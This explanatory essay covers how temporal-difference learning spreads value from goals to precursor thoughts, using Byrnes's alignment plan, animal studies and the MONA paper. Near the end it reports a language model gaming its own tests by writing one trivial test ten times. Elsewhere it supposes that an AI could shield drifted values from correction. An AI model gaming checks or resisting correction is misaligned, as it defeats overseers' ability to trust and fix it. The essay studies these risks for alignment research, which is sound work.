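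The bank of predictors and the single valence signal that determines which thoughts persist are Byrnes's hypothesis. He thinks the anatomy fits but says he has no conclusive evidence. The animal recordings described earlier tracked value as it moved between cues, places and moments in a delay, but not from one abstract thought to another. Applying the backward shift to thoughts is therefore an extrapolation, though a natural one if the brain uses the same learning rule throughout.

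### What changes when the state is a thought

The TD equation stays the same when the state is a thought. But thoughts differ from cues in ways that affect where value goes.

A person can have the same thought long before a reward and when the reward arrives, as the baker does with the thought of the finished loaf. Byrnes thinks this is how people can plan a holiday a month ahead without value having to move back through every moment in between.

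Different thoughts can also contain the same concept, and Byrnes suggests that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted sum of the values of its concepts. If so, someone who comes to love the moon will take some pleasure in moon posters and moon-themed trading cards, even without having seen any before.

Finally, stored value can conflict with what the learner knows. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and though he is sure it would produce intense feelings, the thought of taking it hardly moves him, because his value function has learned little from reading about the drug. An AI might also know exactly which concept its designers meant to reward and still value a different one that happened to be active when the reward came.

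In Byrnes's first approximation to the learning rule, whatever thought is active gets the credit, but the brain probably makes exceptions. Suppose someone doing algebra is about to take a square root when an alarm reminds them of an appointment. Whether the appointment is welcome has no bearing on whether the square root was a good idea, so Byrnes thinks the brain briefly switches off learning at such interruptions. If so, value passes more readily between the steps of one train of thought than between unrelated thoughts that happen to follow one another.

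### The proposal to make an AI value one concept

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes considers giving an AI one *intended concept*, a concept its designer wants it to value for its own sake. His example is "human flourishing". (RL stands for reinforcement learning, and AGI for artificial general intelligence.)

The AI would first learn enough about the world to have the concept of human flourishing. The designers would then look for the matching activity inside it, perhaps by playing it videos and recording what was active when someone said "human flourishing". After checking that they had found the right activity, they would set its value very high. Byrnes also describes a version that uses reward, in which people would label the moments in videos that showed human flourishing and train a predictor on those labels. The AI would then receive reward in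 proportion to how strongly each thought activated the predictor.

Under TD learning, an edited value has no reward to maintain it. Each time the AI thinks of human flourishing and moves on to something less valuable, the error is negative and the edited value falls, much as Pavlov's metronome lost its value when no food followed. The designers would have to protect the edited value from further learning or keep renewing it. A concept that brings reward whenever it is active doesn't lose its value this way, but the reward arrives at a particular moment, when other thoughts may also be active.

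Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future. One difficulty is that the activity recorded from the videos might represent a person saying "human flourishing" rather than flourishing itself. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the checking would be a large task because a brain-like AI could have millions of unlabelled entries in its world-model and would keep changing them as it ran.

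In the comments on the plan, a reader objected that people often value a stand-in for the real thing. Some bodybuilders inject an oil that makes a muscle look bigger without making it stronger, and some people who prize harmony merely avoid arguments. Such mistakes can be hard to correct because people judge any proposed correction by the values they already have. Byrnes replied that the bodybuilders are not a true parallel because nobody has set a purpose for bodybuilding. That is a fair distinction, but the reader's point about correction does not depend on a designer having set a purpose.

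The plan also relies on value spreading back to earlier steps. If only human flourishing had value, the AI would have to work out how charging its battery serves flourishing every time the battery ran low. Byrnes thinks a practical AI would need to store value directly on useful steps, so that charging the battery became appealing in itself. He hopes the intended concept would still keep the highest value. The backward spread of value would therefore help make such an AI competent, but it could also cause its values to drift.

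### Following the credit

Suppose an AI assesses reports. Each time, it thinks "open the report", then "recall the instructions", and then has the intended thought, that the work described would help people flourish. A reward of 1 arrives while that thought is still in mind, and the episode ends. We treat each thought as one state lasting one step, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

| Episodes | Values at λ = 0 (open, recall, intended) | Values at λ = 0.9 (open, recall, intended) |
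|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.34, 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.26, 0.55, 0.88 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.72, 0.87, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.89, 0.99 |
| After long training | 0.81, 0.90, 1 | 0.81, 0.90, 1 |

With λ at 0.9, the first reward gives "open the report" about two-thirds as much value as it gives the intended thought. After five episodes, "open the report" has 69% of the intended thought's value, compared with 2% without an eligibility trace. Most of this difference has disappeared by fifty episodes, so a designer who inspected the AI only early in training could easily underestimate how far value would spread at a low λ.

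Now suppose the designer's detector is slow. By the time it registers the intended thought and delivers the reward, the AI has moved on to "write a summary" and then "check the spelling".

| Thought | After one episode, λ = 0 | After one episode, λ = 0.9 | After long training, either λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the report | 0 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Recall the instructions | 0 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Intended thought | 0 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
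| Write a summary | 0 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Check the spelling | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

Checking the spelling now has the highest value, and the intended thought has become one of the thoughts that lead up to it. At λ = 0, the intended thought gains no value until the third episode. With a longer trace, it gets some credit immediately, but always less than the thoughts that came after it.

The long-run figures assume that these thoughts always occur in this order, but an AI would also check spelling in much of its other work. Suppose that only one spelling check in ten comes before a reward, that the thought is the same each time, and that the AI writes this kind of summary only after the intended thought. The value of checking the spelling then settles at 0.1. At λ = 0, the intended thought gets its value through the spelling check and settles at only 0.08, even though a reward follows it every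 time. At λ = 0.9, it settles at 0.74, because the trace connects it directly to the reward. The choice of λ therefore changes the long-run values, as it did for the red and green lights that shared a wait.

Human brains face the same timing problem. Byrnes imagines walking down the street, thinking about last night's television, when somebody punches him in the back. If his brain assigned credit instantly, he would learn to expect back pain whenever he thought of the programme. He believes attention usually jumps to the pain before the learning happens. Food poisoning needs a different solution. People who feel sick tend to develop a dislike of tastes they encountered a few hours earlier, and neurons that respond to taste carry a chemical mark that lasts about that long. An AI would have traces suited to such different delays only if someone designed them or training produced them.

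### Parts, precursors and situations

In the first example, where the reward is on time, value can still reach things other than the intended concept.

Some of the things that gain value are parts of the same thought. When the AI thinks that the work would help people flourish, it may also be representing the words "human flourishing" and the layout of the page. If its value function adds up the contributions of all three, the prediction error at the reward updates all three at once. If they are all new and always occur together, each ends up with a third of the value. The layout then adds its share to the value of any other thought that contains it, until the AI has encountered the layout often enough without a reward. The value spreads through features that the thoughts share, rather than moving back in time, so neither a shorter eligibility trace nor steeper discounting would prevent it.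 Blocking might, if the concept of flourishing already had its full value before the layout first appeared.

"Recall the instructions" ends before the intended thought begins, so it can gain value only if the learner passes credit back to an earlier moment, either by bootstrapping or through an eligibility trace.

Situations that are not thoughts about the goal can also gain value in this way. Suppose that half the reports from one client lead to the intended thought three steps after they arrive, but only one in twenty from another client do. A report's arrival then has a value of 0.36 if it comes from the first client and 0.04 if it comes from the second. An AI that could influence its own workload would have a reason to favour the first client, whether or not that helped people.

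A single feature can gain value by both routes. If the first client's name stays on the screen throughout, it predicts the intended thought beforehand and is also part of the AI's state when the reward arrives. A designer could separate the two routes by adding steps between the arrival of the report and the intended thought. With γ below 1, the added steps would reduce the value from prediction but not the value the name gains by being present at the reward.

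### Thoughts that the learner chooses

One objection to treating thoughts like cues is that an AI produces its own thoughts, whereas an experimenter decides how often a rat hears a tone. In Byrnes's model, the AI produces more of the thoughts that have high valence. Once "recall the instructions" has gained value, the AI may think it more often, even when no report is open. Such a precursor could then take up more and more of the AI's thinking.

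TD learning has a reply to this. When the AI recalls the instructions and goes on to something worthless, the error is negative. With α at 0.1, seven such repetitions cut the value of the thought by more than half. If only a quarter of its occurrences lead to the intended thought and the rest lead nowhere, its value settles at about 0.23 instead of 0.90. Choice even helps here, because the thoughts that an AI overvalues are the ones it returns to, and each return is a chance to correct them. (An undervalued thought may never get that chance.)

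The reply works less well if the AI moves from one overvalued thought to another. Suppose it alternates between two thoughts that are both worth 0.9 and never receives a reward. With γ at 0.9, each visit lowers a thought's value by only about 1%, compared with 10% when nothing of value follows. Without discounting, each thought would keep the other's value at 0.9 indefinitely.

Byrnes thinks the brain's steering subsystem eventually interrupts predictions that keep confirming themselves. He cites the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy cured his fear of heights by standing at the top of a tall ladder. Burns was terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared. Byrnes interprets this as a prediction of fear that kept confirming itself until an innate circuit cut it off. The story is one man's memory of an event at school, so it illustrates the idea but is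 only weak evidence for it.

The reply fails altogether if the precursor leads to the intended thought and that thought triggers the reward. A person who daydreams about cake gets no cake, so the daydream should lose value unless it sometimes leads to a real plan or is enjoyable in itself. But in the reward version of the "human flourishing" proposal, a daydream about flourishing people might activate the concept more strongly than the dull work of helping them would. Every repetition would then be rewarded. If the AI cycled through its three thoughts without a pause, their values would settle at 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69, well above their values when each episode ended after the reward.

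To avoid this, the value function would have to distinguish imagining an outcome from carrying out a plan to achieve it. Byrnes thinks that people's brains contain signals that mark the difference and that the value function learns to use them early in life. It can learn this because a real cake provides a reward that an imagined one doesn't. If the AI's reward depends only on whether a concept is active, its training doesn't include this difference in reward.

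### Value-like signals in language models

Byrnes thinks today's language models are a different kind of system from a brain-like AI because most of their ability comes from imitating human text. But researchers can already examine the models' internal activity while they reason. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched that activity for signals that resemble value and TD errors.

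Xu and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small separate network that takes a language model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe learned by TD, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They then removed the probe's least important inputs and found that it predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of a layer's units as with all of them. They call the remaining units "value neurons".

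To find units that track TD errors, the researchers divided answers into paragraphs. After each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and used the share of correct results as the value at that point. They used the change in this share from one paragraph to the next as the TD error. A second probe could predict large changes from a similarly small set of units, which the researchers call "dopamine neurons". In one example, such a unit became more active when the model found a key step, and in another its activity dropped when the model made a mistake.

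The researchers switched off value neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model by setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75% to an average of 20% across four layers, whereas switching off the same number of random units left it at 75%. In one of these layers, switching off the value neurons also lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

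Xu and colleagues describe this in their abstract as causal evidence that the units encode information about reward, but in the section on the experiments they call the results preliminary and note that a probe trained on different answers might pick out different units. The chosen units might also overlap with those that have unusually large activity, and switching off such units could disrupt reasoning whatever they represent. The recall tests don't rule this out, because a small disturbance has many more chances to cause a mistake in a long chain of reasoning than in a short factual answer.

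The value signal is also fairly weak before the model starts to answer. Given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the probe ranks them correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by question length alone gives 62%, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the question looks. By the end of the answer, the probe's accuracy is mostly above 80%.

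Even if the units track the chance of success, that is not the same as valence, because a model could represent that an answer is likely to be right without this making it more inclined to continue. The probes learned from TD errors, or learned to predict them, while the language model stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show that the model uses such errors to learn. The researchers also didn't follow the units through the model's training, when any movement of value from the final answer to earlier steps would have happened.

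## Whether precursors can come to be valued more than the goal

Byrnes's plan for an AI that values human flourishing relies on value spreading back to useful steps, such as charging the battery. He raises the problem that an AI reflecting on its aims might come to prefer those steps to flourishing itself. He answers that if a step X gets its valence from contributing to Y, X ends up with some valence, but less than Y. He therefore thinks it reasonable to hope that flourishing would keep the highest value and prevail when the AI considered what it cared about. He would accept a weaker result, as long as the AI kept some of its liking for flourishing.

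This argument has four premises, any of which can be false: X brings no reward of its own, X leads only to Y, the learned values are accurate, and reflection favours whichever concept has the highest value.

### A limit on inherited value

When values are accurate, a state X with no reward of its own is worth γ times the average value of the states that follow it, weighted by how often each one follows. An average can't be larger than its largest member. If the best of the following states is worth M, then

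V(X) ≤ γM

If γ is 0.9, X's value is therefore at most 90% of its best successor's value. If γ is 1, X's value can equal its best successor's but not exceed it.

The rule that X is worth less holds only if M is positive. A state that always leads to something worth −1 has a value of −0.9, which is higher than its only successor's. This exception matters little for an intended concept, because its value is meant to be positive.

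If X has a positive value and no reward of its own, at least one of its successors must be worth V(X)/γ or more, which is higher than V(X). So however far value spreads, the state with the highest value must be one that brings reward. This is the best support for Byrnes's hope. If thoughts of flourishing were the AI's only source of reward, at least one of those thoughts would be valued more than any precursor that brings no reward itself.

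A precursor can be worth more than the goal if it brings a small reward of its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, if writing a summary brings a reward of 0.2 and then leads to an intended thought worth 1, the summary is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.1.

### Precursors that lead to several things

The proof compares a precursor with its best successor, which may not be the intended concept. Suppose a precursor leads half the time to the intended concept, worth 1, and half the time to something else, worth 3. The average is 2, so with γ at 0.9 the precursor is worth 1.8, more than the intended concept. With these values, the same is true whenever the more valuable outcome follows the precursor more than about 6% of the time.

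Byrnes suggests that designers could set every other value to zero at the start, which would remove such rivals for a while. The rivals could return if the AI also received reward for something else, such as finishing its work. Even with a single source of reward, a precursor can be worth more than some rewarded thoughts if the reward varies. In the version of the plan that rewards a thought according to how strongly it activates the concept, a routine thought about helping someone might get a reward of 0.3, and a vivid picture of a perfect society might get 1. A step that leads to the vivid picture would then be worth 0.9, three times as much as the routine thought.

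Money is an everyday example of a precursor that can come to be valued more than the goals it leads to. Suppose a person has one of four needs each day, all equally likely. Bread is worth 3 when they are hungry and 0 otherwise, and the same is true of a coat, medicine and a train ticket for the other three needs. If the person's brain stores one value for each object regardless of need, each object's value averages 0.75. Money can buy whichever object the person needs that day, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7.

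This doesn't contradict the proof, because money leads to bread when the person is hungry, and bread is then worth 3. But Byrnes's argument depends on comparing concepts, and the concept of money has more than three times the value of any single thing it buys. An AI with several aims might come to value computing time in the same way.

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill used money as an example of something people first want as a means and later want for itself. Everyday evidence is mixed. Misers keep saving long after they stop planning to spend the money. But when shops stop accepting an old banknote, most people lose interest in it at once, without a long series of failed purchases.

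### Adding up valued parts

In Byrnes's model of composite thoughts, a combination of precursors can also outscore the goal. In the example of the AI that assesses reports, the intended thought was worth 1, recalling the instructions 0.90 and opening the report 0.81. The AI then thinks of a plan to open as many reports as possible and recall the instructions for each, leaving no time to consider whether the work helps anyone. If the value of a thought is the sum of the values of its parts, this plan scores 1.71.

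If the value is instead an average of the parts, the plan scores about 0.86, below the intended thought. Byrnes describes the value function both as additive and as a kind of weighted average, so his model doesn't determine which score is right. If the values are added, even small ones can accumulate, so a plan that contains ten useful habits worth 0.2 each would score 2.

Experience would correct the mistake. If the new plan leads to nothing of value and α is 0.1, each attempt lowers the value of each part by a tenth of the plan's current score, and after three attempts the plan scores 0.88. But this correction comes too late if a single attempt does lasting damage. An AI that picks the highest-scoring of many imagined plans will also tend to pick plans whose scores are too high, including those that addition has inflated most.

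If the value of a thought were simply the sum of the values of its concepts, a plan to end human flourishing would get a high score because it contains the concept of human flourishing. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because such a thought has two steps, with human flourishing present in the first and absent in the second. In his account, the value drops from 1 to 0 between them, and this drop gives the thought a negative valence. He says he is still unsure of the details.

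### Values that lag behind

A learner's values are seldom fully accurate, because the world changes. Suppose an intended thought is worth 1 and its precursor 0.9, with α at 0.1 and no eligibility trace. If the reward falls from 1 to 0.5, the intended thought starts to lose value immediately, but the precursor can fall only after the intended thought has fallen. After ten episodes, the precursor is worth 0.78 and the intended thought 0.67. The precursor is worth more from the third episode to the thirty-second. The intended thought is then worth more again, and the values settle at 0.45 for the precursor and 0.5 for the intended thought. With λ at 1, both would fall together and the precursor would never be worth more.

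### An error that never cancels

Further experience removes this kind of lag. In a model of addiction by A. David Redish, it makes the overvaluation worse. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, started from the fact that cocaine raises dopamine directly. If dopamine signals the TD error, the drug creates an error that has nothing to do with how good the outcome was. Leaving aside his treatment of delay, the error on taking the drug is the larger of two quantities:

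δ = max[r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D]

Here D is the extra dopamine from the drug. The error is never smaller than D, so each dose raises the prediction, however high it already is.

In Redish's simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. With α at 0.1 and the drug as the last event of a trial, the value of the state before the drug reaches 1 after about 36 doses. It then rises by 0.0025 with each further dose, reaching about 3.4 after 1,000 doses in total, more than three times the reward that follows. Ordinary TD learning passes this inflated value on to earlier cues.

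The drug's effect depends on the lower limit in the equation. If the drug only added D to the usual error, the value would settle at 1.025, and the drug would act like a slightly larger reward. A programming mistake that kept an AI's prediction errors from falling below some positive number would have the same effect as Redish's drug.

The simulated learner chose the drug more often as it gained experience, though it could still choose an alternative reward if that was large enough. It also became less sensitive to the drug's price. As prices rose, it cut back on the drug about half as steeply as on natural rewards. Redish suggested that this might explain why programmes that pay people to stay off cocaine are only partly effective, and predicted that they would work best early on.

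He called it "highly unlikely" that values really grow forever, because the brain adapts to drugs. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the model behaved in much the same way.

The model predicts that trained animals will show two dopamine responses, one to the cue and one to the drug. Experimenters had already found both in rats trained with cocaine. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) adds that later recordings showed the two responses in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which the model did not predict.

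Two other tests went against the model. In one, rats learned to press either of two levers for the same dose of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value, since even a small dose produces a positive error, but the results did not fit this prediction. The model also predicts that blocking will fail with drugs. A cue that already predicts cocaine can't reduce the error to zero, so animals should still learn about a second cue. In the first test of this prediction, the animals showed normal blocking.

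In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) asked whether the prediction held for only some animals. Most of their rats showed blocking with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. All the rats showed blocking with food, so a general difference in learning can't easily explain the result. Redish takes this as support for his model in the minority of animals that lose control of their drug use. The idea is reasonable, since most people and animals that take drugs don't become addicted, but he adopted it after the earlier tests had failed. He now regards the runaway error as one of several possible causes of addiction.

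### When the goal loses its value

Even without a drug, a precursor can keep its value after the goal has lost its own. Psychologists test for this with *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for cheese. In a separate stage, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it has eaten cheese, so that it no longer wants any. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing now produces nothing, so it can't learn anything new about the result. If the rat works out the consequences of pressing, it will expect unpleasant cheese and press less, but if it relies on a cached value for pressing, it will press as before.

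Redish reports that after devaluation, rats usually press less if their training was short and keep pressing if it was long. Psychologists call behaviour that survives devaluation a *habit*. For a simple TD learner, the lever would still be worth 0.9 while the cheese was worth, say, −1. If pressing began to produce cheese again, the first error would be −1.8, and with α at 0.1 the lever's value would fall below zero on the seventh press.

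A learner with only cached values would ignore devaluation from the start, so the rats with little training must have recomputed the value of pressing from what they knew about its result. Long training seems to change which method controls behaviour. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) explains this in terms of thoughts. At first, walking to a shelf appeals to someone only because they are thinking of the sweets there. After many repetitions, the value has moved back to the walk, and they may set off without thinking of sweets.

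In one experiment, the same rats used both methods within a few seconds. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever that gave them access to food behind a flap, then tested them when they were full. They pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained when full and tested when hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Opening the flap, the action closest to the food, depended on the rats' current hunger, while pressing the lever depended on the value it had gained in training. The smell of food at the flap may have contributed to this difference, but a later experiment designed to test the effect of distance also found that past experience mattered more for the earlier action.

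The answer can also depend on how an experimenter measures value. In one common test, the number of lever presses required for each reward doubles, from one to two, then four, and so on up to a thousand or more. Redish notes that rats in this test press more for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when the same rats could choose between a cocaine lever and a saccharin lever, most chose saccharin. He thinks repeated pressing draws on habit, while choosing between levers draws on planning. If so, no single measure can establish which reward the rats valued more, and the same problem could arise in comparing how much an AI values the intended concept and a precursor.

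### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In a 2014 experiment, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge showed how quickly an animal can reverse a learned value. Their rats had always had enough salt. In a test cage, a metal lever came out of the wall for eight seconds, and then a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dislike the lever, and one rat stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with chemicals that made them crave salt strongly. When the lever next came out, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted the salty water while craving salt.

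A cached value can't explain this, because every squirt had lowered the value of the lever and no later reward had raised it. A standard TD learner would have kept avoiding the lever. The rats must have known that the lever predicted salt in particular, and combined that knowledge with their current need.

Byrnes thinks the brain does this with the separate predictors in his model. One predictor, trained on past squirts, signals that a salty taste is coming. The innate circuits of the steering subsystem respond differently to the same signal when the body lacks salt. He also allows for a simpler explanation, that the rats had sometimes been slightly short of salt earlier in life and had learned from mildly salty food that salt was good at those times.

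*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* also reported preferences that followed current need. The rats drank salt solution in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. When tested with no drinks available, rats that lacked sodium preferred the compartment where they had drunk salt solution, and the others preferred the one where they had drunk water. When the experimenters swapped which rats lacked sodium, the preferences swapped too.

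Rats don't always manage this. Anthony Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. The others had to find out from experience that it was good for thirst. (With weaker sugar water they didn't need to, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they already knew.)

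Byrnes suggests that timing explains the difference. The salt came the instant the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press and then walk to their drink. In his view, predictions of specific things such as salt or nausea fade quickly with distance from the event, while valence spreads much further back. He cites Dickinson's story of a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from too much wine. The next morning he went looking for watermelon, and felt ill only when he saw the stalls. The plan to get watermelon still appealed to him even though watermelon no longer did.

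In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because after an experience like that, even the distant thought of watermelon can make a person feel sick. But if he is broadly right, recomputing value corrects the steps closest to a goal first, and the steps furthest from it keep their outdated value longest.

Lever pressing can also mislead an experimenter about what an animal has recomputed. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, a lever opened a door to salty water for some rats and to plain water for others. The other door opened by itself. When the researchers made the rats crave salt, both groups pressed equally often. Rats pressed more if they had tasted more salty water in the cage, whether or not the lever had produced it. Byrnes's explanation is that the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

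### Animals that pursue the cue

Some animals prefer to interact with the cue even while they still value the food. If a lever comes out of the wall just before food drops into a tray, some rats approach the lever and gnaw it, which psychologists call *sign-tracking*. Other rats go to the tray and wait, which is called *goal-tracking*. Both kinds of rat have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers will work to see the lever.

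Researchers compared dopamine in two lines of rats, one bred to move about a lot and one bred to move about little in a new environment. The active rats were sign-trackers and the less active ones were goal-trackers. The dopamine response moved from the food to the lever that predicted it in the sign-trackers, but not in the goal-trackers. An animal can therefore learn that a cue predicts food without the cue gaining much value of its own. This is a problem for the simplest TD account, in which predicting reward and having value are the same thing.

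A rat that gnaws the lever usually loses nothing, because the food comes anyway. A stricter test makes the cue compete with the food. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams lit a key before giving pigeons grain, but withheld the grain if the pigeon pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking and lost much of their food. This doesn't prove that they valued the key more than the grain, since pecking at something that predicts grain may be partly innate and hard to suppress. But an observer who judged the birds' aims by their behavior would get them wrong. Experiments that made the food unpleasant have had mixed results on whether sign-tracking persists.

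Animals can also come to work for drug cues. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011) let rats give themselves cocaine, with lights accompanying each dose. Later, the rats could press a new lever that produced only the lights. After 24 cocaine sessions, they pressed this lever more than one that did nothing, but after three sessions they did not. The lights had gained value with repetition, though the experiment didn't compare them with the drug.

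### Means that become ends

Philosophers distinguish *instrumental* preferences, for things people want as a means, from *final* preferences, for things they want for their own sake. Byrnes thinks there is no deep difference between the two in the brain's algorithms, because a thought with high valence guides behaviour in the same way wherever its valence came from. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, but after a while he found himself taking it out without knowing why. He also points to a survey that asked people whether they cared about beautiful things existing deep underground, where nobody would ever see them. He was most struck by the idea that some people would have to stop and think before answering, which they might not need to do if the brain kept a separate list of final goals.

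In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, gave a related account of how reward shapes values. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent doesn't automatically come to want reward. If a robot is rewarded for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens the processes that made it notice the litter and carry it there. The robot may then care about litter and bins rather than the reward signal. Turner's account isn't limited to a stored value function, but it similarly implies that a process that once served a goal can keep steering behaviour after the goal has gone.

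The main reply is that planning and further experience correct such values. Rats with little training stopped pressing for cheese they no longer wanted, and salt-starved rats immediately reversed a dislike. People can do more because they can ask why they want something. Byrnes himself expects intelligent machines to notice and resolve conflicts among their preferences, as people often do.

Planning, however, needs some way to score outcomes. A planner that counts only real reward, and looks far enough ahead to find it, will give a useless precursor a value of zero. But most planners look a limited distance ahead and then rely on the stored value of the state they have reached. Suppose the intended thought no longer follows from recalling the instructions, but the stored value of recalling them is still 0.9. A plan that reaches the recall in three steps scores 0.9³ × 0.9, or 0.66, if the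 planner stops looking there. A plan that reaches the intended thought in five steps scores 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The planner will keep choosing the route to the precursor until experience lowers the stored value or the planner looks one step further.

Planning can also serve an inflated value instead of correcting it. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop to buy drugs is not following a well-practised habit. Planning can even keep a value from changing. Byrnes has heard that tobacco helps concentration but won't try it because he is afraid of becoming addicted. He uses his present values to decide which future values to allow. This protects a good value, but an AI that had come to value a precursor could protect that value in the same way.

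A reader of Byrnes's plan made the case for experience with the example of a child who seems to want sweets for their own sake, but wants them less after eating too many and feeling sick. The reader concluded that what people call a final goal may only be one whose purpose they haven't yet noticed. Byrnes instead said that the child really did want sweets, and that innate circuits then sent a negative reward that changed the child's values.

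If Byrnes is right, the child's correction came from a body that reacts badly to too much sugar, and an AI has no such source of correction unless its designers supply one. If they set the value of flourishing once and gave the AI no further reward, it would have only its existing values to correct it. A correction may also come too late. Byrnes notes that if an AI's current desires led it to wipe out humanity, its regret afterwards would be no consolation.

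An experiment on an AI could test the dispute more directly than one on rats. Designers could break the link between a precursor and the intended concept, tell the AI that they had done so, and give it time to plan. If it still pursued the precursor, even when that meant getting less of the intended concept, it would in practice be treating the precursor as an end, wherever the precursor's value came from.

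## Ways to limit the spread of value

A designer who worries that an AI will pursue a precursor for its own sake could try to limit the spread of value, which could mean several things. In the AI that assesses reports, the value of recalling the instructions settled at 0.90 and the value of opening the report at 0.81, just below the intended thought's value of 1. The designer might want fewer precursors to have any value, so that opening the report stayed at zero. They might accept the same precursors but want smaller values, such as 0.09 instead of 0.90. They might accept values of any size as long as a precursor lost its value promptly once it stopped leading to the intended thought. Or they might leave the values alone and make sure that they never determined what the AI chose.

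A method can achieve one of these aims without the others. Dividing every precursor's value by ten doesn't change which of two precursors an AI prefers, and a value of 0.09 still beats an alternative worth zero. A value of 0.90 may do little harm if it vanishes when the goal changes. Any limit also has to leave the AI able to work, and in Byrnes's plan stored value keeps the AI charging its battery.

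### Cutting the eligibility trace

One way to stop credit at a boundary comes from Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins described in his 1989 doctoral thesis. A Q-learner stores a value for each action in each state and updates it towards the reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next. Sometimes it experiments with an action that it doesn't currently rate as the best. What follows is poor evidence about the best course, so a version called Watkins's Q(λ) sets every eligibility trace to zero at that point, and later rewards give no direct credit to the actions before the experiment.

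A designer could cut the traces at any point, for example as soon as the AI reaches the intended thought. With α at 0.1 and both γ and λ at 0.9, the first reward then raises only the intended thought's value, to 0.10. But in the second episode, when the AI moves from recalling the instructions, which has a value of 0, to the intended thought, an error of 0.09 occurs just before the cut and raises the values of both earlier thoughts.

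| Episodes | Value of recalling the instructions, traces intact | Value with the traces cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| After long training | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Bootstrapping still passes value back past the point where the traces are cut, because the update includes V(next). In a learner with a separate value for each state, cutting the traces therefore delays the spread but achieves none of the four aims in the long run.

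To permanently stop value from moving back past the boundary, the designer would also have to remove V(next) from the update there, as if the episode ended at that point. The values of recalling the instructions and opening the report would then stay at zero. The AI would have fewer valued precursors, but nothing it had learned would lead it to open a report.

### Approval instead of inherited value

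Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed making this cut after every step and letting an overseer supply the missing foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of present and future rewards. Under MONA, the agent chooses each action to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

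where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. This is the same as setting γ to zero and adding a new reward. Opening the report would earn approval if the overseer thought it a useful step, whether or not the intended thought followed.

MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues were concerned with hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself. The early step, or precursor, brings little or no reward and is attractive only because of what it makes possible later. If no value flows back from later steps, training gives the agent no incentive to take it. The researchers used causal diagrams to prove a version of this, showing that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence the immediate result, its reward and the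 approval, but not any later state or reward.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small test environments. In each environment, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far back they credited those rewards.

In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that required sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and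 its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality held-out tests. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds.

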